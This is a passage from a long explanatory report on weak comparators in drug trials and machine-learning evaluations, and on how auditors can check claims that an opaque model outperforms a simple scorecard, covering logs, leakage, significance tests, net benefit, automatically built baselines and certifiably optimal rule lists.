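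Counting successful trials also ignores the size of the benefit. If a drug would extend survival by one month over the best treatment and by four months over a worse one, either trial would count as one success. Because 84% of trials with good controls succeeded, weak controls could not raise the success rate much, but they could still make the benefit look larger. Three quarters of the trials had no published results, and the missing results could change the comparison in either direction.

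A larger sample suggests the opposite. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from a review of 387 cancer trials in leading journals, in which 33 of 43 trials with suboptimal controls were positive (77%), compared with 177 of 344 others (51%). The difference is 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 39). Weak controls may not have caused all of it, because company-sponsored trials had suboptimal controls more often than academic ones and may also have succeeded more often for other reasons, such as better early evidence.

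### Innocent reasons for an inferior comparator

Large cancer trials take years, and if a better treatment arrives during the trial, patients in the control arm may still be receiving the old one. In the review of 387 trials, 19 of the 43 suboptimal controls had been adequate when enrolment began. The researchers in those trials did not choose a weak comparator, though they could sometimes have changed the control arm or stopped the trial once the standard of care changed.

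Standards also differ between countries. In 2022, an advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opposed the approval of sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, partly because the trial had compared it with chemotherapy rather than an immunotherapy authorised in the United States. Zhang and colleagues allowed for such differences by accepting a control in an international trial if American regulators or guidelines had endorsed it. But only three of the 31 suboptimal controls that Hilal and colleagues found in the American data seemed to have been chosen because they were easier to obtain abroad.

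Cost is another reason companies choose weaker comparators. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the expected difference between the treatments. If a company expects to beat an older drug by 10 percentage points and the best drug by 5, the trial against the best drug needs about four times as many patients. A small company might be unable to afford that trial even if it wanted to run it. Some companies may also believe that drugs of the same class work equally well, so that it matters little which one they use as the comparator.

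Companies also have good reason to test drugs that are likely to succeed. They see the results of smaller trials before they pay for a large one, and drop many drugs along the way, so a high success rate partly reflects sensible selection. But researchers should enrol patients only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial on weight gain that compares a drug known to have little effect on weight with one known to increase it. The sponsor can be confident that its drug will do better, and doctors learn little from the result.

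Control arms sometimes do better than planned. According to *Comparator Event Rates, Baseline Activity, and Operational Selection Pressure*, published in October 2026, this happened in 43% of the late-stage cancer trials that researchers could check. The paper suggests that it can happen in multiple sclerosis when a highly effective drug is already on sale, because the patients most likely to relapse may take that drug rather than join a trial in which they might receive something weaker. Those who do join then have fewer relapses than expected, whichever treatment they get.

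### Rules on the choice of comparator

The main technical guideline is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (ICH E10), adopted in 2000 by the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the industry. It covers placebos, active comparators, untreated groups, different doses of the same drug, and patients from outside the trial. To keep comparisons fair, the guideline says researchers should consider whether too low a dose made the comparator seem ineffective, or too high a dose made it seem hard to tolerate. They should also avoid filling a trial with patients who have already failed to respond to the comparator. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin must not exceed the smallest advantage over a placebo that the comparator can reliably be expected to have.

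These principles cover most of the faults described above but leave room for judgement. For example, a company may defend a dose because it appears on the comparator's official label, which is how risperidone came to be tested at up to 10 or 12 mg a day.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists. They may also use a placebo or a less effective treatment if there are compelling scientific reasons and patients face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. Ethics committees apply such principles before a trial starts, so they can prevent a weak comparison.

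When a company registers a trial, it enters the treatments, the number of patients and the main outcome in a public database, so outsiders can later check whether it changed the comparator or the outcome. In the Chinese study, all 453 trials were registered and had an ethics committee's approval, but 60 still had a suboptimal control. Registration did allow Zhang and colleagues to find those 60, including the many that had not published results.

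In Europe, a company may have to justify its comparator twice. *Views of European Drug Development Stakeholders on Treatment Optimization* (Saesen, Lejeune and colleagues, 2020) explains that the European Medicines Agency assesses whether a drug may be sold, and each country then decides on its price and whether to pay for it. To make the national decision, officials carry out a health technology assessment, which compares the drug with the treatments it might replace. *Enhancing confidence in complex health technology assessments by using real-world evidence* (November 2025) notes that these assessors sometimes consider a trial's comparator irrelevant.

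EU member states now do part of this work jointly under a regulation on health technology assessment. The regulation has applied to new cancer drugs and advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, since January 2025, and will cover all new medicines from 2030. The assessors, not the company, specify which patients, comparators and outcomes the evidence should cover, based on what the member states need. Standards of care differ between countries, so one drug may need several comparators. The company must submit evidence for each, and each country still makes its own decision about payment.

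The assessors cannot make a company run another trial. If the company's trial used a different comparator from the one they chose, it may have to rely on an indirect comparison. Suppose the new drug beat chemotherapy by 10 percentage points in one trial, and the assessors' chosen drug beat it by 8 in another. The indirect estimate is a 2-point lead for the new drug. If each trial's result has a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the indirect estimate is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The method also assumes that the two trials enrolled similar patients.

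### Gradual decline through non-inferiority trials

A series of fair trials can still lead to a poor standard of care. Suppose drug A, the established treatment, helps 60% of patients, a placebo helps 40%, and regulators accept a new drug if it is less than 10 percentage points worse than the drug it is compared with. Drug B helps 55% and passes. The next company compares drug C with drug B, and C passes with 50%. After two more steps of the same size, the newest drug helps 40% of patients, no better than the placebo, even though each drug was 5 points worse than the one before and so met the regulators' limit.

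How likely this is depends on how often slightly worse drugs pass. A trial usually has enough patients to give a drug that is exactly as good as the comparator a 90% chance of success. With the usual 95% confidence interval, the chances for other drugs in a trial of that size are:

| True shortfall of the new drug | Chance of passing as non-inferior |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A quarter of the margin | 68% |
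| Half the margin | 37% |
| The whole margin | 2.5% |

Each drug in the example falls short by half the margin and has a 0.37 chance of passing, so the chance that all four pass is 0.37⁴, or about 2%. A complete collapse is unlikely, then, if only one candidate is tested at each step. A partial decline is much more likely, particularly if many companies test similar drugs and any one that passes can serve as the next comparator.

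Researchers can prevent the decline by always using the best established drug as the comparator, even if a newer one has been accepted as non-inferior to it. They can also base the margin on how much better the comparator is than a placebo. If a placebo is ethical, adding a placebo arm shows directly whether both drugs still work.

### What carries over to AI models

Most of the comparator faults in drug trials have a counterpart in machine learning. Giving the comparator drug at too low a dose resembles tuning a baseline badly, and giving it to patients who have already failed to respond to it resembles testing on data that suit the new model. The remedies differ more, mainly because testing a model costs much less than testing a drug.

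Heres and colleagues acknowledged that only repeating a trial without the suspected fault could show whether that fault had changed the result. For a drug, that means new patients and often years of work. An auditor who suspects that a lender's scorecard is weak, and who has the data, can retune it and score the same applicants again, perhaps within a day.

Both models can also score every applicant, whereas most trials give each patient only one treatment. This makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually difficult sample lowers both models' results. Suppose each model's AUC has a standard error of 0.01. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.014 if the models were tested on separate groups, and about 0.006 if they scored the same applicants and their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

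Because old models are easy to rerun, they can also be used to protect against gradual decline from one replacement to the next. A bank that replaces its model every few years can keep the original scorecard, refit it to recent data and include it in every comparison. To do the same, a drug company would have to pay for another arm in each trial.

Rerunning works only if the records contain the outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a new scorecard that would have accepted them is hard to judge. In a hospital, doctors may act on a model's warning and prevent the illness it predicted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Having human experts judge the recorded cases again also takes considerable work. Researchers still need a trial to find out whether patients do better when doctors use a model.

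Registration is also less useful for model comparisons because they are easier to run than trials. A developer with stored data can compare two models privately, adjust the weaker one until the gap is the desired size, and then register the comparison as if it were new, whereas a company can hardly treat hundreds of patients in secret before it registers a trial. Registration would be more convincing if somebody other than the developer held the test data.

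Medicine's other advantage is a recognised standard of care. Guidelines name the treatment, often with a dose and route, and their publication dates show what researchers could have known. Even so, Zhang and colleagues excluded 52 trials because no earlier Chinese guideline covered them. Many prediction tasks have no comparable standard, especially those that use a lender's private data. A standard that named logistic regression would also have to specify its variables and settings.

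A poor comparator can harm patients in the control arm, so ethics committees have a reason to intervene before a trial begins. A weak scorecard tested on old records does harm only later, if a regulator approves an opaque model that was not needed.

Heres and colleagues suggested that companies ask the maker of the rival drug to recommend its dose, since the maker knows the drug best and wants it to do well. An AI regulator could likewise let someone else choose or prepare the comparator, but a simple model such as logistic regression often has no maker to ask, and no company that would lose money if a bank tuned it badly.

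## How an auditor can check a claim from the developer's records

An auditor can check much of a claim of superiority in six steps, without building a model. The auditor gets a precise claim signed by the developer, obtains the logs, compares what each model received, looks for misuse of the test data, reruns both models on fresh cases, and tests the difference in their performance. Getting the signed claim and the logs first leaves the developer less room to adjust the comparison afterwards.

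How much an auditor can check depends on access. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank that buys a model may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology, and nobody can complete the middle steps without these. It also describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by independent, objective experts with enough influence to get a model changed. An auditor who lacks that influence may never get to see the logs.

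### Fixing the claim

The auditor first asks the developer to sign a short statement of the claim. For the invented lender, it might read that on loan applications from 2026, the network's AUC is more than 0.02 higher than that of the best points score with up to 20 variables. This covers the task, population, metric, margin and comparator. The statement should also specify the statistical test and, if there are several datasets, how they will count. In *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025) warn against setting out to show that "our method is better", because "better" can mean too many things to be testable.

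"The best points score" is still vague, so the auditor could add a definition from *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a strong baseline as a model that people can interpret directly and that a researcher has tuned for the task (for instance by adding non-linear terms) and evaluated with suitable measures, including one related to practical use.

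This step needs only the developer's cooperation. It exposes a developer who later changes the score or drops a group of applicants, but not one who privately tried ten versions of the claim and signed the one in which the network won. The best defence against this at this stage is to compare the signed statement with the model's intended use. If the lender plans to use the network for small business loans, a claim about mortgages is irrelevant.

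### Reading the logs

The auditor then asks for a record of every configuration the developer tried for either model, including failures. Each entry should give the date, hyperparameters, random seed, data version, validation score and computing time. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *The worst of both worlds* that claims in machine learning are often hard to refute because researchers do not disclose such details.

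The logs show whether the new model had more tries than the baseline, which can create a lead by itself. They can also provide evidence of intent, which the final scores rarely do. For example, if the baseline scorecard reached 0.83 in March and the developer reported 0.79 for it in June, neglect is unlikely to explain the lower figure.

A developer can evade this step by running trials without logging them. The auditor can look for missing trials by comparing the logs with computing bills, scheduling software records and the code's history. If the logs show 50 network runs of two hours each, but the bill shows 1,000 hours of processor time, the developer should explain the other 900 hours, which may belong to other projects. Bills are little help in finding unlogged scorecards, because a laptop can fit one in seconds. A developer could therefore still hide a scorecard that did too well.

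A developer can also pad the log with 100 scorecard trials whose settings had no chance of success, so the auditor has to read the settings as well as count the trials.

### Comparing what each model received

The auditor next sets out, side by side, each model's trials, computing time, search ranges, input variables and data preparation. Eimer and colleagues say that developers should standardise their tuning decisions across all methods and justify any exceptions. They call the opposite "asymmetric evaluation" and give the example of a researcher who uses 80% of the computing budget to refine a new method, leaving very little for the baselines.

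A best value at the edge of the range tried suggests that the search stopped too early. For example, if the scorecard did best with ten variables and the developer never tried more than ten, the auditor should ask for a trial with 15. A validation score that was still rising when the trials ended suggests the same problem.

Unequal data preparation can matter as much as unequal tuning. Wolfrath and colleagues re-examined a study that predicted which COVID-19 patients would die. Only 1.83% did, and the original researchers had designed their neural network to handle such a rare outcome but had not adjusted the baselines for it. When Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gave the deaths more weight, its AUC was about 0.83, compared with about 0.7 for the published network. They split the data differently from the original study, so the two figures are not exactly comparable,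 but the gap is large.

For this step, the auditor needs the code and a description of every input variable. Skilled work is the hardest thing to trace, because a month spent designing variables for the network might appear in the log as one extra trial. The code's history should at least show when those variables were added and whether anyone tried them in the scorecard.

### Looking for misuse of the test data

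The auditor must also confirm that nobody used the test set to choose between configurations. To do this, the auditor finds every place where the code reads the test outcomes and checks that the developer settled on the final configuration before the first test score appeared. A developer who tuned on a second copy of the test data, kept elsewhere, could still pass this check.

Information can also leak from the test set by accident. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a false link between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The link is absent in real use, so the model usually scores better in testing than it will in practice. They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and regard this as a minimum. They distinguish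 eight types, and an auditor can look for each:

| Type of leak | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | The developer scores the model on its own training cases | Compare the case numbers in the two sets |
| Joint preparation | Averages that include test cases fill gaps in the training data | Read the order of steps in the code |
| Joint choice of variables | The developer keeps the 20 variables that best predict default across all the data | Shuffle the outcomes and repeat the whole procedure |
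| Duplicates | One application appears in both sets | Search for identical records |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood pressure drugs | Find out when each input becomes available |
| Data from the future | The model learns from 2025 and the test covers 2023 | Compare the dates |
| Related cases | The same patient appears in both sets | Match identities |
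| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism leaves out borderline cases | Compare the test set with the population in the signed claim |

When the auditor shuffles the outcomes at random, nothing can predict them, so a sound procedure should give an AUC close to 0.5. If the developer chose the variables before splitting the data, the AUC will tend to be higher. The check doesn't detect illegitimate inputs, because shuffling breaks their link with the outcome too.

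Leakage can raise the scores of both models, but a flexible model may gain more from it. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists believed that complex models were far better than logistic regression. Every paper in the review that claimed such an advantage had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

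They also propose a form with 21 questions on which researchers explain why their model is free of leakage. But the form depends on researchers answering accurately, and *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* notes that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers when the data cannot be shared. Its suggestions include a lockbox, a portion of the data that is not used until the final evaluation.

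### Rerunning both models on fresh cases

For the fifth step, the auditor needs working copies of both models, the code that prepares their inputs, and cases with known outcomes that the developer has never seen. A lender's auditor could use loans that customers took out after the developer finished the network, once enough time has passed to see who defaulted.

A rerun detects invented scores, most kinds of leakage and results that depended on a lucky test set, and it can also reverse a ranking. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt a transformer, a type of neural network, that predicted heart disease in patients from Cleveland. It classified 90% of the test patients correctly, compared with 87% for logistic regression. The dataset had 303 patients and the original study used a tenth of them for testing, so this lead amounts to about one patient. On patients from other places, the regression classified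 74% correctly and the transformer 70%. The regression also caught more of the people with heart disease (81% against 65%), but it correctly cleared fewer of those without it (64% against 79%).

The developer might submit a version of the network that it doesn't plan to use. To prevent this, the auditor can record a hash of each file when the developer signs the claim. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. The fresh cases must also come from a source that the developer doesn't control.

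A rerun cannot expose a weak scorecard, which will be just as weak on fresh cases.

### Testing the difference

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 fresh cases, and that each model says yes or no to each one. The results are:

| | Simple model right | Simple model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque model right** | 800 | 60 |
| **Opaque model wrong** | 40 | 100 |

The opaque model is right on 860 cases and the simple one on 840, so the difference is 2 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether such a difference could easily be due to chance. It ignores the 900 cases on which the models did equally well and uses only the 100 on which one was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally good, those 100 should divide about evenly. The statistic is

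(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.046, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4.6% of the time if the models were equally good. The standard error of the difference is

√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.00998

or about 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.04 to 3.96 points. It lies above zero, so the opaque model passes a rule that accepts any lead. But it also includes values below one point, so the auditor has not shown that the model is better by a one-point margin. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate and the observed lead stayed at 2 points, the auditor would need about 3,800 cases to show that.

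Even the weaker conclusion depends on which version of McNemar's test is used. The exact version, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of approximating them, gives a *p*-value of 0.057, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A developer who could choose the version after seeing the results would choose the approximate one, so the signed claim should name the version.

The auditor needs both models' answers to every case, not just the totals. If only the opaque model had been right on 130 cases and only the simple one on 110, their accuracies could still be 86% and 84%, but McNemar's statistic would be only 1.67 and the *p*-value about 0.20. McNemar's test applies to right and wrong answers. For a difference in AUC, the auditor needs another test that accounts for both models having scored the same cases, such as DeLong's.

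### Repeated training and several datasets

McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed, which is appropriate if a regulator is approving one particular network. If the claim is about the method, or if the bank will retrain the network every year, the auditor must also allow for random variation between training runs. Suppose the network's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the scorecard comes out the same every time. The standard error of the lead from one run then rises from 1 point to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the interval widens to −0.8 to 4.8 points.

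Training the network ten times would cut the part of the error that comes from training to about 0.3 points, but not the part that comes from having only 1,000 cases. Because all ten runs cover the same 1,000 people, pooling them as if they were 10,000 cases would overstate the evidence. With 600 pooled cases in the network's favour and 400 in the scorecard's, for example, McNemar's statistic would be 40, which looks overwhelming. Eimer and colleagues recommend varying things such as the starting values as far as the budget allows, while keeping the hardware and software constant.

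Testing on more datasets makes it more likely that the new model will win on at least one by chance. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent datasets, the chance that the new one has a statistically significant win on at least one is about 40%. The auditor can prevent this by holding the developer to the datasets named in the signed claim, or by requiring stronger evidence on each.

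Averaging the results has its own problem, because one dataset can supply the whole lead. A position paper from May 2026 applies three simple checks to such averages. Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than the best average score, and tests whether the model with the better average also has these properties:

| Property | Calculation | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
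| Meaningful size | Average lead divided by the standard deviation of the leads across datasets | 0.2 or less |
| Consistency | Share of datasets on which the model wins | 60% or less |
| Stability | Smallest share of datasets whose removal would end its lead | 20% or less |

For example, a model that leads by 12 points on one dataset and trails by half a point on each of nine others has an average lead of 0.75 points. It fails all three checks, with values of 0.19, 10% and 10%.

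Oh compared 1,702 pairs of top models from ten public leaderboards, usually taking 20 models from each. In about 52% of these pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one check. The rate ranged from 39% on a general knowledge test for language models to 75% on a set of forecasting tasks. It also depended on the score used. For the same forecasting models and datasets, the rate was 62% with average error and 75% with average squared error, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate.

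These figures do not show how many published claims would pass, because Oh examined pairs of models on leaderboards. There may never have been a claim that the ninth-place model was better than the tenth. The thresholds are also debatable. Oh writes that the failure rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with more lenient thresholds, but this cannot be right, because four are already below 50% with the standard ones. The checks are still useful because they need no new experiments. An auditor with only one lender's data could apply them to different years, regions or types of loan.

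### Whether a lead improves decisions

A model can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, because accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Net benefit corrects for this by weighing the cases that a model catches against its false alarms. If doctors act when a patient's predicted risk is above a cut-off *t*, then

net benefit = (cases caught − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of patients

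Imagine that the 1,000 cases in McNemar's example are patients who may have cancer, and that doctors order a biopsy when the predicted risk is above 10%. This cut-off implies that missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. Suppose the 60 patients whom only the opaque model classified correctly are healthy, and the 40 whom only the simple model classified correctly have cancer. Switching to the opaque model would then prevent 60 unnecessary biopsies but miss 40 more cancers. Net benefit would change by

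(−40 + 60 × 1/9) / 1,000 = −0.033

Switching to the opaque model raises accuracy by 2 points, but is as bad as missing 33 more cancers per 1,000 patients without avoiding any biopsies. The opaque model would be the better choice only if doctors set the cut-off above 40%.

A 2019 contest to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how much a standard score can differ from a measure of clinical usefulness. According to Wolfrath and colleagues, the winning team's model had an AUC of 0.868 on data from the two hospitals that supplied the training cases. The organisers also scored the models by clinical usefulness, with penalties for missing sepsis. At a third hospital, whose data the teams had never seen, the five best teams all had negative scores on this measure. The change of hospital caused part of the failure, so the AUC might have fallen there too.

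### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards could give an auditor much of this information before the audit starts. Four recent ones differ in what they ask about the comparator:

| Standard | Intended for | What it asks about the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of medical prediction studies | Reasons for each type of model, the tuning steps, and the measures used to compare models |
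| PROBAST+AI | People judging such studies | Nothing |
| REFORMS | Scientists who use machine learning as evidence | A description of every model trained, reasons for the types chosen, and a justification that the baselines are appropriate |
| COSEAL guidelines | Researchers who study how to select and tune algorithms | A simple, well-known baseline with the same tuning budget |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) introduced a 27-item checklist of what a paper should report. The items include confidence intervals and the number of patients used for tuning and for evaluation, both of which help an auditor. But the checklist does not cover whether the comparator was any good, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality.

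PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a model's own score is trustworthy. Its 34 questions include whether the researchers avoided leakage and whether they evaluated performance appropriately, for example by net benefit. None of the questions concerns a rival model, so a study could get a good rating even if the regression its model beat was badly tuned.

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) present a 32-item checklist in *REFORMS*, including a section on leakage. They ask for a script that reproduces every reported result, which would save an auditor much of the work of rerunning the models. However, they exclude commercial prediction, partly because a company can easily see later whether its predictions came true. The checklist would therefore not cover a lender's comparison of a network and a scorecard.

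The guidelines that Eimer and colleagues published in December 2025 for COSEAL, a research network, come closest to what an auditor needs. Eimer and colleagues recommend that a baseline ideally receive as much tuning as the new method, whether that tuning is manual or automated. They also suggest giving a simple method two, four or ten times the usual resources, to see whether it could match the new method with more computing alone. These are recommendations to researchers, and no regulator enforces them.

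Compliance with the medical reporting standards is patchy. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies. On average, those that used machine learning met 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items, while those that used conventional statistics met 38.1% of the older TRIPOD items. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the checklists differ and almost all the studies came out before TRIPOD+AI. But TRIPOD had been available since 2015, and only 30% of the studies said they followed it.

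Reporting varies between fields. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found average compliance of 60% with the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline across 28 studies of cancer patients. Of the 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), 64 reported an AUC or a similar measure, but only 37 assessed clinical usefulness, for example by net benefit. The studies described hyperparameter tuning inconsistently. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) omits a full PROBAST+AI assessment because many studies reported too little about tuning and protection against leakage for the assessment to show anything except poor reporting.

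None of these reviews reports how often researchers describe how they tuned the comparator. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that should make future reviews easier to compare, but the system measures compliance with a checklist that doesn't cover how strong the comparator is.

### What query access can establish

Sometimes an auditor can only send cases to a model and read its predictions, as a customer would. If the auditor has fresh cases with known outcomes, this access is enough to measure the model's accuracy, its AUC and its net benefit at a chosen cut-off. The auditor can also repeat the queries months later to check whether the developer has changed the model.

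An auditor who can query both models can also run McNemar's test, which can confirm that the network outperforms the developer's scorecard. An auditor who can query only the network has to compare its results with the scorecard's published figure, which came from different cases. If the network scores 0.84 on the new cases and the developer reported 0.79 for the scorecard on the old ones, the gap may exist only because the new cases are easier.

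An auditor cannot learn from queries how many configurations the developer tried, which inputs the scorecard lacked, or whether anyone looked at the test set. The auditor may see the effect of leakage, because the model will score lower on fresh cases than in the developer's report. But a change in the population can cause the same drop, and the auditor cannot tell the two causes apart without the code.

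A developer that runs the model itself can also cheat more easily. It could recognise the auditor's queries and answer them with a slower, better model, or have staff correct the predictions. The auditor can make this harder by sending the queries through ordinary customer accounts, mixed with real traffic. That may be impossible for a credit model, because its inputs can include account histories that only the bank holds.

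The most serious gap is that neither the full logs nor unlimited queries to both models can show how well a competently built scorecard would have scored. The logs may show that the developer put little effort into the comparator, but somebody has to build a better scorecard to find out how much that affected the comparison.

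## Building the rival model independently

Logs and queries can't show how well a better scorecard would perform, so someone with a reason to make it succeed has to build one and test it on the same cases as the complex model.

An auditor learns more when an independently built rival does well than when it does poorly. Suppose the invented lender claims that its network, which reaches 0.835 on fresh cases, beats every points score by more than 0.02. If an outsider's points score reaches 0.83 on those cases, and there are enough cases to rule out luck, the claim is false. If it reaches only 0.80, the claim could still be true, but the outsider may simply have lacked the skill or time to build a better one.

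An auditor can ask a language model to write the rival, run a program that searches a whole class of interpretable models, or open the problem to competitors.

### Baselines written by a language model

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (October 2026), Ellington, Wang and colleagues selected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals without looking at any baseline results. Each paper proposed a deep learning method, for example to predict how well a compound dissolves or how tightly a drug binds to a protein.

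Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, made five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt it wrote one script, which could run for up to 30 minutes on four ordinary processors. It had no internet access or pretrained models, and the researchers withheld the test answers.

To compare tasks with different scores, Ellington and colleagues defined the strength of a baseline as

strength = (baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (published score − trivial predictor's score)

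A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than a trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the published method. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

One task was to predict the force of people's fingers from electrical recordings. The typical error was 5.59 for the trivial predictor, 1.95 for the published method and about 1.91 for the median automatic baseline, so

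strength = (1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = 1.01

The baseline therefore achieved 101% of the published method's improvement over the trivial predictor.

Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the baseline matched or beat the published score. Six tasks with a strength below 50% pulled the mean down. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, structures written as text, or atomic coordinates, rather than tables. However, the language model did well on some other tasks with such inputs.

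A scorecard can have a high strength and still trail the network by enough to matter to a regulator. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, so the lender's poorly tuned scorecard, at 0.79, has a strength of 0.29 / 0.335, or 87%. Yet it falls 0.045 short of the network, more than twice the margin of 0.02. At a strength of 95.5%, a scorecard would reach about 0.82 and trail by 0.015. The network would then fail a rule that requires the 0.02 margin but pass one that accepts any lead. An auditor should therefore compare the difference between the original scores with the margin.

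### How far to trust the automatic baselines

Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no scorable predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting them as zero lowers the mean strength to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. A human auditor would probably have fixed most of these errors and rerun the scripts.

The documentation the language model read also included the published score to beat for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This probably helped less than it might have, since each attempt allowed only one run and the model could not keep adjusting until it reached that score. Claude's training data may also have included some of the papers or datasets, which would be less likely with a lender's private records.

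The comparison with the published methods is also approximate. Ellington and colleagues used published scores rather than rerunning the networks. For 13 tasks, they compared a baseline's score on one split of the data with a single published figure, which was sometimes an average over several splits. They could also include only papers with open data. Researchers who share their data may choose baselines more carefully or work on easier problems, so the baselines might do better or worse against papers without open data.

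In a further experiment on nine tasks, the training data mattered much more to an independent builder, for most tasks, than the developer's account of the method. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the training data, and 0.82 without the paper. It was 0.62 with the abstract and a tenth of the training rows, and 0.17 with the abstract and no training rows.

The finger-force task was an exception. Its documentation included an instruction to fit a separate predictor for each person and direction of movement. In the further experiment, the language model did not receive that instruction, and the strength of its baseline fell from 1.01 to 0.15, even though it had the full paper. An auditor who saw only the second result would have concluded that no simple baseline came close to the published network.

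More computing may also help. On nine tasks, the mean strength was 0.88 for single half-hour attempts and 0.96 when the language model could revise its script for five hours. The difference was not statistically significant, and the model could read the published scores only in the longer runs.

The larger problem for a performance condition is that these baselines were rarely interpretable. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. If no script used both, only 25 used neither. The instructions required a reasonable baseline but not a simple one. The study shows that a model built with few resources often comes close to a published network, but not that an interpretable one does. An auditor could repeat the study but require every script to produce a points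 score with at most 20 variables. The baselines would probably perform worse, but the original study does not show how much worse.

### Searching a whole class of models

CORELS, the program that found Rudin's three-rule list, searches only interpretable models and can prove that it has found the best one of its kind. It minimises the training error plus the penalty *λ* for each rule.

In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) set *λ*, the penalty for each rule, at 0.005 for predicting new crimes. Each training set contained about 6,200 people, so a rule had to prevent about 31 mistakes to be included.

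CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. Later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover, so they cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best complete list so far has an objective of 0.35, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of all cases. A total penalty of 0.01 for those two rules brings that list's objective to at least 0.355, so CORELS can skip every list that starts with them. Once it has examined or excluded every possible list, it certifies that the best one is optimal.

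Angelino and colleagues tested how well these rule lists and COMPAS predicted which of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, would be charged with a new crime within two years. Over ten rounds, each tested on a different tenth of the people, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both accuracies had a standard deviation of almost 2 points across rounds, so the two were practically equal. Always predicting no new charge would have been right about 54% of the time. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, while the lists used only age, sex and the number of previous offences.

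The comparison favoured the rule lists in one respect, because CORELS was trained on Broward County data and COMPAS had been built beforehand. Angelino and colleagues also had to convert COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, into yes-or-no predictions of a new crime. They counted 5 or more as a yes, as journalists at ProPublica had done, but another cut-off might have suited COMPAS better.

They also trained eight other algorithms on the same data, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. None differed significantly in accuracy from the others or from CORELS, which fits the Rashomon-set argument. But they ran most of the eight with default settings, so careful tuning might have produced a more accurate opaque model.

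An auditor can use part of the search to calculate a limit on accuracy that applies to opaque models too. If ten people have identical inputs and three of them are charged again, any model that uses only those inputs must make the same prediction for all ten, so it gets at least three wrong. Adding up these unavoidable mistakes gives the highest accuracy any model could reach on those cases. If the lender's simple model is already near that limit, a network with the same inputs can't be much more accurate on them.

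### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers only rule lists made from the same conditions, at the same *λ*. If the best such list still performs poorly, the auditor can blame the class of models or the inputs, not the search.

The certificate does not prove that the list is the best for new cases, although training accuracy in the Broward County tests was never more than about a percentage point above test accuracy. How a variable is divided into bands also matters. Angelino and colleagues replaced ProPublica's three age bands with five, which separated people aged 18 to 20 from those aged 21 to 22. The best lists used these narrower bands, and a certificate based on the original three would not have covered them.

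A developer could exploit this by supplying poor conditions or setting *λ* too high. A list with no rules, which always gives the more common answer, is wrong at most half the time, so its objective is at most 0.5. At *λ* = 0.1, the penalties for five rules add up to 0.5, so a list with more than five rules can't be optimal. The developer would get a genuine certificate for a list that could not match the network. The auditor should therefore choose *λ*, or ask for results at several values.

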